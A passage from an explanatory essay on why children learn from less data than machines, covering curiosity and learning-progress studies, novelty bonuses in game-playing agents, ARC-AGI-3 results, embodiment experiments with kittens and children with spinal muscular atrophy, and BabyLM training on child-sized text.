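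Stahl and Feigenson's experiment shows better learning about one object over a few minutes. It doesn't show how much surprise reduces the data infants need, because it didn't measure how many more lessons the other infants would have needed to learn as much. Infants also don't see cars pass through walls in ordinary life, so the effect there would have to come from smaller surprises.

### Choosing between tasks

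In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment much like the girl's three games. They asked 382 adults to guess which of two foods each monster liked. The monsters came in four families. In the easiest, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the answer. In the next, they differed in two features but only one mattered, and in the third the answer depended on both. In the last, the food was random, so there was nothing to learn. Everyone made 15 guesses on each family and then 250 more on whichever families they chose.

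Half of the people, chosen at random, were told to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. They spent 37% of their guesses on the random family, compared with 25% for an even split. The others, who could do as they pleased, spent 23% on it. So adults do fall into the noise trap, and being told to learn seems to push them towards it. Still, 88 of the 196 people with the learning goal mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 without it.

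Ten and colleagues then modelled how attractive each family was to each person:

U = w₁ × PC + w₂ × LP

PC is the share of the last 15 guesses that were correct, and LP is the change in that share from the first part of those guesses to the second. A person with a negative w₁ seeks families where they make many errors, much as a learner driven by prediction error would. A person with a positive w₂ seeks families where they are improving. The two terms together predicted choices better than either alone for more than 70% of people.

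Some people chose almost entirely according to their errors, while others chose according to their progress. Of those who followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who followed errors. The groups began to differ after about 80 guesses, when the people who followed errors started choosing the random family.

The study by Ten and colleagues is the best evidence that the right curiosity signal makes people learn more from the same number of examples. But they didn't assign people to a signal, and someone who quickly works out the hard rule will make progress on it, stay with it and appear to be guided by progress. The average person also gave progress very little weight (about 0.07 on a normalised scale, with large differences between individuals), so most people's choices depended on other things.

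Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, tested the same idea on 87 four-year-olds. Three cartoon characters hid behind a hedge on a touchscreen, and the children tapped where they thought each would reappear. The characters differed in how regular their hiding places were and how often they moved to a new area. The children got no reward for a correct guess, could switch characters whenever they liked, and played for about four minutes.

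When a child switched, she tended to pick a character she had played with less, or one on which the model predicted she would make more progress. Expected progress multiplied the odds of picking a character by 1.42 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.99), so the true effect could be close to zero. Expected prediction error had no detectable effect. Adults in a related experiment also stayed longer where they were making more progress (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*).

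The four-year-olds as a group did not get reliably better at the game, so this study shows a preference but no gain in learning. The children who did improve were more likely to leave a character when their progress slowed, while those who didn't improve tended to do the opposite. Poli and colleagues point out that good choices may have helped the children who improved, or that learning may have changed how those children chose.

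### Novelty bonuses in machines

The idea of learning progress came to psychology from computer science. Around 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a program for errors in its model of the world. He soon changed the reward to improvement in that model, because rewarding errors would attract the program to noise. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* traces the psychological theory to later work in robotics by Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer. In their best-known experiment, a robot dog on a baby's play mat kept a running error rate for each kind of action and favoured the kinds whose error was falling fastest. Over time it moved on to more complex activities, in an order that nobody had programmed.

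Engineers later used a simpler signal, novelty, to deal with games in which rewards are rare. Most programs that learn from reward begin by acting more or less at random. If a game gives its first points only after one particular sequence of ten moves, and there are 18 possible moves each time, a random player will need about 3.6 trillion attempts on average. A novelty bonus rewards the program before it scores any points:

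reward = points + β × 1/√n

Here n is how often the program has already been in a similar situation, and β sets how much novelty counts.

Never Give Up, which DeepMind published in 2020, used a bonus of roughly this form to learn 1980s Atari video games. The agent could still have got stuck watching random flicker, since every flickering screen is new. To prevent this, Never Give Up trained a network to work out which move had led from one screen to the next, and measured novelty using only the features that this network relied on. These features mostly describe things the player can influence, so flicker earned little bonus. Its successor from the same year, Agent57, also learned when to explore and when to go for points. It was the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set.

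Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames to do this, about 42 years of a single game at normal speed. A later DeepMind version needed 390 million frames, or 75 days. The human testers had about two hours' practice on each game. The bonus let programs find rewards they would otherwise have missed, but even the later version needed hundreds of times as much play as the testers. Some of that difference exists because the testers already knew what ladders, keys and monsters were.

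### Games without instructions

The newest models have closed this gap on a test of this kind of exploration, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of small puzzle games on a coloured grid, with no instructions or stated goal. A player presses keys or clicks on cells, sees what changes, and has to work out the rules and how to win. The games avoid letters, numbers and familiar pictures, and a random player should beat a level less than once in 10,000 tries.

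The test measures marginal sample efficiency by counting actions. If a person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the machine needs *a*, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. A machine that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Ten members of the public try each game, and *h* is roughly the median number of actions among those who finish the level.

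The Foundation says people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. Its designers reworked any game that failed this test, so machines are judged on games chosen because people can solve them.

In March 2026 the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Much of the difficulty came from the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history in long games. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

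ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the next model's September results on 55 games that aren't public. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, adds the results announced in December, including the winner of a competition for open-source programs that run offline.

| 2026 | System | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | Basic prompt | 0.5% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness, with notes the model chooses to keep | 62.7% |
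| September | GPT-6 Astra | Adapter that preserves its reasoning | 99.9% |
| December | Tufa Labs, competition winner | Offline, on the competition's own games | 72.6% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapter that preserves its reasoning | 100% |

A machine that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score 62.7%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the gap between the two September scores to the harness. The harness's role matters for judging how general the model is, but less for judging sample efficiency, since a person also remembers what she was thinking a minute ago.

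On launch day, ARC Prize reported that Astra had used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, though it later revised five of its published metrics. GPT-5.6 had already come close on the 25 public games. *Tycho* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 a purpose-built system for working out the rules, and the model finished all 183 levels using 45% as many actions as the human baseline. It equalled or beat the best recorded human attempt on 22 games. ARC Prize warns against reading much into results on public games, because designers can tailor their systems to them. For example, one harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

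On this test, the best models now need less new experience than a typical adult because they compute more between moves. ARC Prize found that Astra often built a compact world model of an unfamiliar game, a set of rules that predicts what each action will do, and used it to plan. Other teams have models write these rules as computer programs, as in *Schema* (2026). With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, and the maximum run cost about half as much because the model needed fewer moves. The human testers finished most games in a few minutes, whereas the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game.

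None of this needed a curiosity signal during play. The models learn each game in context and get no reward for novelty, so their exploration comes from habits learned in training and from reasoning about the game. But they have already trained on trillions of tokens, and the games are small worlds in which every move gives a clear result. The random monsters in Ten's study and the shifting hiding places in Poli's are harder in one respect, because a learner has to decide whether a pattern exists at all.

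### Does curiosity save data over a lifetime?

To measure how much experience curiosity saves, researchers would need learners who differed only in their curiosity, and would calculate the ratio of the amounts of experience they needed to reach the same skill. Nobody appears to have done this for anything as broad as a childhood. Yoked experiments last only an hour or so, and researchers cannot remove a child's curiosity for 18 years.

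The closest long-run evidence is de Boer's study, which followed infants from 8 months to three and a half years and then gave 60 of them an intelligence test. The study measured curiosity by how closely an infant's looking time tracked information gain. This measure and parents' education together explained 22% of the variation in IQ, with parents' education contributing almost nothing.

That figure depends on fitting a flexible curve. The preregistered straight-line analysis by de Boer and colleagues found no relationship (p = 0.27), and a simpler curve explained 10%. When they split the children into thirds by curiosity, only the most curious third, 20 children, showed a link. Even a firm link would not show that curiosity caused the higher scores, and an IQ score doesn't measure how much experience a child needed to reach it.

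Differences between children give a rough check on how much data a child saves by choosing its experience. The central guess for active learning is that choosing well multiplies a child's effective data tenfold. If so, a child with no say in its experience would reach at 18 what other children reach before they turn two. If small differences in curiosity mattered in proportion, the least curious children should lag visibly. De Boer found no sign of this in the lower two-thirds of the sample, but every infant in the study was curious to some degree, so the comparison can't show what a complete lack of curiosity would do. The sample was also mostly from educated families, with few low scores.

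How much children steer their own experience is easier to estimate. Poli and colleagues cite a finding that children between three and four ask more than 100 information-seeking questions an hour. If each answer ran to five words, their questions would prompt about 500 of the roughly 2,000 words that Patel assumes a person takes in each hour. That quarter is close to the third assumed in the estimate for active learning, but it is probably too high as a lifetime average, because the count most likely comes from time spent talking with adults.

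Researchers can run an experiment on machines that they can't run on children. They could start identical networks from random settings in the same simulated world, making one curious by rewarding it for learning progress and giving another the same amount of randomly chosen experience. A third, yoked network could receive a recording of what the curious one saw. Researchers could then compare how much experience each network needed to reach the same scores on tasks none had practised. The Agent57 experiments included part of this comparison for single video games. A test of general competence would need a world with as much to discover as a child's, because a curious network can only benefit from choosing its experience if there is something worth finding.

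## Does human learning depend on a body that acts in the world?

A curious child crawls to the cupboard, pulls out a pan and drops it, and each movement changes what she sees and hears next. A language model gets no such interaction from the text it trains on, so this is a plausible reason why children can learn from less data.

Some researchers claim that acting speeds learning, so a child who moves about needs less experience than one who can only watch. Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics takes this view of language. She credits toddlers' quick progress to the way they handle and mouth objects, crawl towards new toys and point at whatever interests them. Others make the stronger claim that a learner who never acts won't learn, however much it watches. Whether acting is necessary may depend on the skill. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle by watching, but it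 doesn't follow that seeing, talking and reasoning need the same kind of practice.

### What watching can't show

One argument that learning requires acting in the world is that watching alone cannot always reveal what causes what. Suppose a toy has a lamp and a bell that always come on together. The lamp may set off the bell, the bell may set off the lamp, or a hidden timer may control both. All three explanations predict the same sights and sounds, so a child could not tell them apart however long she watched. If she switches the lamp on herself while the toy is off, the bell rings only if the lamp controls it. If the bell stays silent, she can ring it by hand and see whether the lamp lights. If it doesn't, the timer controls both.

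But the child can learn the same fact by watching her father turn on the lamp and hearing the bell ring, provided she understands that he chose when to do it. However, adults in Samiei's experiment who only saw another person's tests did worse than those who ran their own, though nearly half of the observers still solved the harder problem.

A learner can't find out second-hand what its own movement commands do. When a cat walks forward, the scene in front of it expands. If its brain can predict the change each step causes, it can treat any other change as movement in the world. The psychologist Richard Held argued in the 1950s and 1960s that animals learn to make these predictions by moving and seeing what happens, and he tested whether they could learn to do so any other way.

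### The kitten carousel

In 1963 Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on the subject. They raised kittens in darkness except for three hours a day, when they put them in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten could walk and the other was kept from walking. A mechanical linkage moved the second kitten along with the first, so both saw much the same scene. Psychologists later used similar yoked designs to study people who choose their own examples.

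Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a platform with a shallow step on one side and what looked like a steep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, but those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. Held and Hein concluded that kittens need to move themselves to develop normal visual skills.

In 1970 Hein and colleagues tested whether the riding kittens had failed only because they were too frightened or too passive to respond to what they saw. Each kitten walked with only one eye open and rode with only the other open. When they used the walking eye, the kittens avoided the drop and stretched out their paws to meet an approaching surface. They failed both tests when they used the riding eye, so a general fear of moving can't explain the deficit.

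The deficit was also narrow. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* describes another experiment, in which kittens wore a collar that hid their paws from view when they moved them independently. The kittens still stretched out their legs normally as a surface came near, but they couldn't guide a paw to a target, the one skill they had been unable to practice.

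Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the carousel result. In 1988 Walk and colleagues proposed that the riders had failed because they were bored. They let some kittens watch toy cars on a racetrack and others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups could tell the deep side from the shallow side, although neither had walked. Kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing interesting to watch could not. Inattention might also explain the one-eye result, since a kitten may have paid less attention while riding. So kittens can learn to see depth without walking, though they may have to pay attention to what they see.

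Held's work on adults had a similar history. In 1958 he and Hein asked people to mark the corners of a square while looking through a prism that shifted their view sideways. People learned to correct for the shift if they watched their hand while moving it themselves, but not if the hand stayed still or an experimenter moved it. In later experiments, people wearing prisms adapted if they walked around but not if they rode in a wheelchair, even one they controlled themselves. But several teams found no difference between active and passive movement, and two reported adaptation with no movement at all. By the late 1970s most researchers had concluded that active movement helps people adapt but isn't essential.

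Experiments on mice have since found clearer effects inside the brain. Attinger (2017), in *Visuomotor coupling shapes a sensorimotor circuit in mouse Cortex*, raised mice in virtual reality. For some, the scene moved in step with their own movement, and for others it moved at random. Only the first group developed normal visual processing in the upper layers of the visual cortex. Mice usually show a burst of activity there when the scene fails to match their movement, but the second group lacked this response until they experienced the normal link between movement and vision. These experiments show that brains use self-movement to learn how movement changes vision, but they provide little evidence about whether a child needs to crawl to learn grammar.

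### Three million steps

Children get a great deal of practice at moving. *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (Adolph et al., 2012) reports that infants aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during free play, or one fall every 139 steps. The Daily Mail's *Mini marathons* gives daily totals of 14,208 steps and 102 falls, which assumes six hours of activity. At that rate, an infant would take about 3 million steps and fall more than 20,000 times between 12 and 19 months.

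Walking is therefore a poor example of learning from little data. A language model may attempt a training task thousands of times, but infants practise walking far more often than that, and every fall gives them immediate feedback. They do seem to lose little by switching from crawling to walking. Adolph and colleagues found that new walkers travelled farther and faster than expert crawlers while falling about as often, which may explain why competent crawlers start to walk.

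Practice at one movement may teach little about another. In other studies by Adolph, infants who had learned to avoid risky drops while crawling had to learn to avoid them again when they began to walk. This fits the findings on the kittens with collars. It also suggests that the infants had not learned a general idea of dangerous heights that they could use in either posture. Researchers did not assign the infants to crawl early or late, so other differences between them could account for part of the result.

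Handling objects might help with language more directly. McQuillan, Smith and colleagues (2019) found that when a toddler holds an object for a while, it tends to look large and central in her view. If a parent names the object at that moment, the child should more easily work out what the word refers to. Toddlers whose parents responded to their play had more of these long holds than toddlers whose parents stayed out of it or took over. Other studies have found that sustained looking and holding correlate with later vocabulary, but a child with better attention might both hold objects longer and learn words faster.

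### Learning with fewer senses

A rich stream of sensation does not seem to explain human intelligence. Byrnes agrees with Patel that people born blind are basically as smart as anyone else, except on tasks that directly involve the missing sense, and he says the same of deafblind people. Yet he estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain, and that vision and hearing together supply more than 99.5%.

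His percentages are rough, but we can combine them with the count at the optic nerve, which gave a sighted 12-year-old about 15 times the information in a frontier model's text. A blind 12-year-old would then get at most about a seventh of the information in the text, and a deafblind one about a thirteenth. The deafblind child would get 99.5% less data than the sighted child and still have general intelligence.

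Patel makes a similar point about language in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where he argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than hearing people do. This is weak evidence because he gives no count, and a deaf child in a signing family can watch conversation all day. Frank's example of a child from a quiet home is better evidence.

Neither Byrnes nor Patel cites test scores, and losing a sense can delay learning even if people catch up later. Their argument also concerns only the amount of sensory input. Blind and deaf children still walk, climb, pick things up and ask for things, so studying them can't show whether children need to act. That requires studying children with normal senses who can hardly move.

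### Children who could barely move

Spinal muscular atrophy comes close to this. This inherited disease, found in about 1 in 11,000 newborns, destroys the spinal nerve cells that control the muscles but leaves sensation intact. In type 1, the most severe common form, weakness begins in the first six months and the child never sits unaided. Without help with breathing and feeding, most die within a year. Doctors have had drugs that slow the disease only since about 2016, so older studies describe children who barely moved throughout childhood.

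Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, examined the records of 22 untreated children aged 3 to 11 at a clinic in Milan. The ten most severely affected had a median score of 13 on a movement scale from 0 to 64, and seven of them breathed through a tube in the windpipe.

Most intelligence tests require speech or skilled hands, so the clinic adapted Raven's matrices, in which a child chooses the missing piece of a pattern from six options. The examiner pointed to each option, and the child signalled yes or no with a sound, an eyebrow or the eyes. The median IQ was 120 and nobody scored below 100. The correlation between movement and IQ was 0.02, effectively zero. Thirteen of the children also completed a grammar test, in which they matched spoken sentences to pictures. Their median score was at the 50th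 percentile for Italian children.

The oldest child, an 11-year-old girl, scored 4 out of 64 for movement and had no functional speech, but her IQ was 110, slightly above the average for her age. If moving normally made every hour of experience twice as useful, she would have had the equivalent of five and a half years of experience and should have scored lower than other 11-year-olds. This assumes that scores on Raven's matrices depend on experience. If they depend mostly on how the brain matures, they are weak evidence about lost experience. The grammar scores are better evidence, since no child can learn Italian grammar without hearing Italian.

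The 22 children were not a random sample. Of the clinic's 74 patients with type 1, Zappa and colleagues included only those who were in stable health, could signal yes and no, and had complete records. Because of this selection and the lack of a control group, the median of 120 probably overstates how well children with type 1 do in general. But if movement were necessary, no child like these should reach an ordinary IQ, yet all 22 did.

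Earlier studies covered milder forms of the disease. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) reviews several by Rivière and Lécuyer on children with type 2, who can sit but never walk. In one, a researcher hid a toy in one of three cups, turned the table halfway round and let the child search. The children with the disease did as well as healthy ones, although moving about ought to teach this kind of spatial reasoning. In another, they did better than healthy children at finding a toy hidden under one of three cloths. Rivière and Lécuyer thought the healthy children reached more impulsively, though weak muscles may have given the children with the disease longer to think. A third study found that they understood words such as "under" and "near" as well as other children did, and were better at using "in front of" and "behind".

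Results for treated children are less encouraging. Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies in *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* and found that general intelligence was mostly normal in types 2 and 3 of the disease but varied widely in treated type 1. The table gives the main results, including some from *Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026). The average score on these tests is 100, and the normal range starts at 85.

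| Children | Number | Test | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, type 1, aged 3–11 | 22 | Raven's matrices | Median IQ 120, range 100–130 | Zappa and colleagues |
| Untreated, type 1, aged 3–11 | 13 | Grammar comprehension | Median at 50th percentile | Zappa and colleagues |
| Untreated, types 1–3, aged 6–18 | 96 | Raven's matrices | Mean IQ 109.6 | Gnazzo and colleagues |
| Type 2, aged 2 | 12 | Finding a toy after the table turns | Same as healthy children | Polido and colleagues |
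| Type 1, aged 3–9 | 12 | Matching pairs by gaze | Worse than healthy children on 3 of 4 tasks | Polido and colleagues |
| Treated, type 1, aged 2–5 | 20 | Developmental and IQ tests | 11 scored below 85, 3 above 115 | Gnazzo and colleagues |
| Treated, type 1, aged 18–30 months | 32 | Developmental test | 14 scored below 85 | Biagi and colleagues |

The poor results on matching pairs came from an experiment in which children answered by staring at a picture for two seconds. The children with type 1 matched identical pictures as well as healthy children did, but were worse at matching capital letters to lowercase ones and numerals to written number words. They may have had less practice with letters and numbers, or with the eye-tracking equipment.

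Biagi and colleagues found that toddlers with better hand skills scored higher on thinking (a correlation of 0.65) and language (0.75). Their overall movement score was not reliably linked to thinking. This fits the idea that children learn by handling objects, but the test itself required handling objects. The toddlers' disease may also affect both their hands and their brains.

Gnazzo and colleagues offer three explanations for the low scores in general. The shortage of protein that kills the motor nerves may also harm the brain. Tests that need quick hands or clear speech may underrate these children. Children who explore less, meet fewer other children and spend more time in hospital may also have learned less. If lack of movement were the main cause, the treated children should outscore Zappa's untreated ones, because treatment improves movement. They score lower, which favours the first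 two explanations. But the comparison is only suggestive because the groups differ in many ways, including that treatment keeps alive children who would once have died before anybody could test them.

### Eyes, wheelchairs and parents

Defenders of embodied learning can reply that Zappa's children did act. Anyone who can move their eyes chooses what to look at, and each glance changes what the brain receives next. Hein later suspected that eye movements are the inborn link from which an animal develops all its other visually guided movements. On this view, the child in the wheelchair can still make the movements that matter most for learning.

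She has other ways to act. Of the 22 children in Zappa's study, 15 used powered wheelchairs, eight with a small joystick and seven with sensitive switches. All but one went to school or kindergarten regularly. Their parents learned to read their signals, and a parent who can tell a child's "yes" from "no" can fetch a toy, open a book or drop a pan on request. So other people did some of the acting that the lamp-and-bell argument requires.

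One test would be to give such children more movement and see whether they learn faster. Gnazzo and colleagues describe an attempt in which 32 toddlers with type 1 received early training in powered mobility. Their social and cognitive scores rose slowly, and the gain became large enough to matter only after 8 to 16 weeks. Toddlers learn a lot in four months even without such training, so this doesn't show that the training caused the gain.

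The reply about eyes and parents seems right, but accepting it means giving up most of the original claim. A child who directs her learning with glances and eyebrow signals is evidence that a very small amount of control may be enough, not that limbs matter. Suppose her mother wants to know which of 1,000 pictures she would like to see. If the mother keeps halving the set and asking which half the picture is in, ten answers will find it, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At one answer every ten seconds, the child can choose any of the pictures in less than two minutes while sending 0.1 bits a second, a hundredth of the rate Zheng and Meister estimate for ordinary human behaviour.

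Control of this kind probably speeds learning, as it did for the adults who chose their own examples. It is harder to say whether a child needs any control at all, because researchers can't measure what a child has learned if she cannot move even her eyes to answer a question. Zappa and colleagues had to exclude children who had no way to signal yes and no. The evidence does support the view that general reasoning depends little on the amount of sensory data a child receives or on the strength and range of her movements.

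### Learning without a body

Moving one's limbs therefore probably explains little of why people need less data for reasoning and language. If normal movement even halved the data children need, severely paralysed children should lag visibly on age-adjusted tests, but most of those who could be tested fairly did not. Halving the data would account for only about a third of one order of magnitude, and the gap in words is more than five orders of magnitude.

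A learner with no body can have the kind of control these children still have. A language model that can ask a question, search a library or run a program changes what it reads next, and it can communicate much more than a child can with an eyebrow. GPT-6 Astra got its results on ARC-AGI-3 by pressing keys and clicking on a grid. Pretraining gives a model almost none of this control, though the text contains reports of what happened when other people acted, including the results of centuries of experiments. A model can learn from those reports that lamps don't ring bells, but like the yoked students, it gets answers to questions that someone else chose.

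Physical skill is different, because the kittens and the crawling infants had to learn each movement by making it. A model trained on everything written about reaching for a cup would still have to learn how its motor commands move a particular arm, which is why robots need practice.

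## What happens when machines are trained on the experience of a child?

If children learn quickly because they get good data, an ordinary learning program should also do well on a child's data. Researchers have tested this with transcripts of what children hear and with video from cameras worn on children's heads. Success would show that the data are enough, but failure would be less conclusive, since either the algorithm or the recording could be the cause.

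### Starting small

Children hear short sentences before long ones, and this order might make language easier to learn. The best-known support for the idea came in 1993 from the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, who trained small neural networks to predict the next word in sentences from an invented grammar. Some sentences had nested clauses, as in "boys who chase the dog run", where a network has to remember that "run" goes with "boys" and not with "dog". The networks failed to learn the grammar when Elman used the whole mixture from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complicated ones. They also succeeded on the full mixture if he erased their memory every three or four words at first and less often later. Elman suggested that young children's short memories might help them in the same way, by hiding long sentences until the children are ready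 for them.

In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut repeated Elman's experiment and found that networks trained on the full mixture from the beginning learned at least as well as those that started small. When they made the language more like English, by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, the networks that started small did worse. Elman's network had probably failed on the full mixture because its connections began too close to zero. Rohde and Plaut argued that such networks learn short-range patterns before long-range ones on their own, so they gain little from training data arranged from simple to complex.

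### A hundred million words

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge chose its budgets of 100 million and 10 million words to match what children hear. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. The smaller budget matches the first two to five years.

BLiMP is the easiest of the challenge's tests to interpret. It consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A program gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual adults score about 88.6%.

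The table gives the main winners of the first three rounds. The second-round results come from Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, and the third-round results from Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. In 2025 the organisers gave separate prizes for language tasks and for resemblance to human behaviour, such as how long people take to read a word.

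| Round | Budget | Winner | What set it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Both | ELC-BERT | Each layer of the network draws on all the earlier layers |
| 2024 | Both | GPT-BERT | Practises predicting the next word and also filling in hidden words |
| 2025 | 100 million, language tasks | Simple Diffusion | Restores hidden words, with less practice on easy ones |
| 2025 | 100 million, resemblance to people | CLASS-IT | Extra training on following instructions |
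| 2025 | 10 million, language tasks | AMLM-Hard-Decay | Practises most on the words it finds hardest to predict |
| 2025 | 10 million, resemblance to people | MoEP | Divides the work among specialised parts of the network |

The best of these models come close to adults on grammar after training on a child-sized amount of text. GPT-BERT scored 86.1% on BLiMP with 100 million words and 81.2% with 10 million. GPT-2, a 2019 design that researchers often use as a standard learner, reaches about 75% with 100 million, well short of adults. In the challenge's overall evaluation, the 2023 winners beat models trained on trillions of words. For the skills it tested, improvements to the learner had cut the words needed by a factor of at least ten thousand.

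Those skills are narrow. Hu and colleagues also tested everyday knowledge of the world by asking models to pick the more sensible of two sentences in context. The best model scored 58.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report weaknesses in grammar too. On constructions that linguists consider hard to learn from what children hear, GPT-2 scored 65% after training on 10 million words. It hardly beat chance on forming questions, and increasing the training text to 50 million words didn't help. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children handle grammar much as adults do by age five, when they have heard about 50 million words.

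Many early entrants also trained their models on the same text dozens of times. In 2024 the amount of computing an entrant used predicted its score well. Since 2025 the organisers have limited training on the larger budget to a billion words, counting repeats, which is about ten readings of the full set. A child hears each remark once, although she may go over some of them in her head.

### Putting the text in order

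Curriculum learning, which orders the training text from simple to complex, has been one of the most popular strategies in the challenge and one of the least successful. In 2023, Warstadt and colleagues described such attempts as largely unsuccessful, although a few brought modest gains. In 2024, curriculum learning was associated with scores 3.6 points lower on average, after adjusting for the other methods each team used (p = 0.055). Changes to the training objective were associated with scores 4.5 points higher, and building a better training set with scores 4.8 points higher. In 2025, curriculum learning was again the most common approach, but the organisers credited the best results to changes in the model or its training objective.

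Entrants in the challenge have ordered training sentences by length, variety of vocabulary and how deeply their clauses nest. Bazin and colleagues conclude that no such ordering has brought consistent gains, but that letting the model's own state decide the order makes a substantial difference. AMLM-Hard-Decay does something similar by hiding the words the model currently predicts worst. Because this method adapts to what one model has yet to learn, it is closer to active learning than a fixed order, which assumes that the same sentence is easy for every learner. The gain was still small. AMLM-Hard-Decay averaged 58.3 on the language tasks, compared with 57.3 for GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained as a baseline. Among models trained on 100 million words, no new entry matched GPT-BERT.

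The fourth round, in 2026, kept both budgets and added a track in which one model learns English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million words in total. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the round's best English BLiMP score as of September was 80.75%, from a model with the 100-million-word budget. A separate Chinese-language contest drew 18 teams, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) names BabyDragon-v4 the overall winner.

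### The way adults talk to children

Besides simplifying their speech to small children, adults repeat and rephrase what they say, as in "Put your shoes on. Shoes on, please. Can you put your shoes on?" Haga and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Variation Sets on Language Model Training Efficiency*, cite evidence that four-month-olds prefer to listen to this kind of speech and that infants find it easier to pick out the words in it. If such speech is especially good for learning language, machines might learn more from it than from other text.

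*SLABERT Talk Pretty One Day* (2023) recounts an early study, by Huebner and colleagues in 2021, which found that a small model learned grammar better from child-directed speech than from Wikipedia. Most later work has not supported this finding. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024), Feng, Goodman and Frank trained two models of different designs, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on about 29 million words from each of five sources. One was CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations between children and their caregivers. Another was a set of fictional conversations with children aged 2 to 15, generated by OpenAI's GPT-4. The grammar test uses words that young children know, and guessing scores 50%. The last column shows how closely a model's judgments of word similarity match people's, with 1 being a perfect match.

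| Training text | GPT-2, grammar | RoBERTa, grammar | GPT-2, word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations with children | 78.3% | 58.4% | 0.24 |
| Invented conversations with children | 78.5% | 78.5% | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 60.8% | 0.32 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 62.6% | 0.38 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 59.4% | 0.42 |

Training on real conversations with children gave GPT-2 its worst results for word meaning and RoBERTa its worst for grammar. Nine tenths of these conversations involve children aged 2 to 5, so they cover fewer topics than the other texts. RoBERTa scored 20 points higher on grammar when trained on invented conversations instead of real ones, while GPT-2 barely improved. The researchers fed RoBERTa each invented conversation whole but cut the other texts into blocks, which may explain part of its gain. Even so, the results suggest that how useful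 training data are depends on the model.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the order in which children hear things matters. They sorted the real conversations by the child's age, divided them into five blocks and trained GPT-2 on each block ten times before moving to the next. It scored 75.6% on grammar with the youngest children first, 77.6% with the oldest first and 76.9% in random order. Repeated runs of the same experiment varied by more than a point, so these differences mean little.

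Sentence order within a conversation mattered somewhat more. Shuffling the sentences within each real conversation lowered GPT-2's grammar score by a point and RoBERTa's by about two, and knowledge of word meanings suffered too. Shuffling the invented conversations did little harm. Their sentences average 13 words, versus about four in the real ones, so each makes more sense alone.

Feng and colleagues take these results as support for the view that children have a much more efficient learning algorithm. The results show that the words adults choose, and the order in which children hear them, are not enough to make GPT-2 learn like a child. But a transcript leaves out tone of voice, pointing and the objects being discussed, such as the shoes a child can see when an adult says "not that one".

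### What a toddler sees

Cameras record some of what transcripts leave out. The longest-used collection, SAYCam, comes from three children who wore a head camera for about two hours a week from age six months to about two and a half years. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) reports a total of 472 hours, 194 of them from one child.

Toddlers' views seem to be better training data than adults' views, at least for learning to recognise toys. In 2018 Sven Bambach and colleagues fitted toddlers and their parents with head cameras and eye trackers while they played together with the same toys, then trained image-recognition networks on what each had seen. The networks trained on the toddlers' views recognised the toys better. As in McQuillan's study, a toy in a toddler's hands often fills her view, and toddlers also turn toys to odd angles that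 adults rarely see. Parent and child were in the same room with the same toys, so the difference came from what the child did with them.

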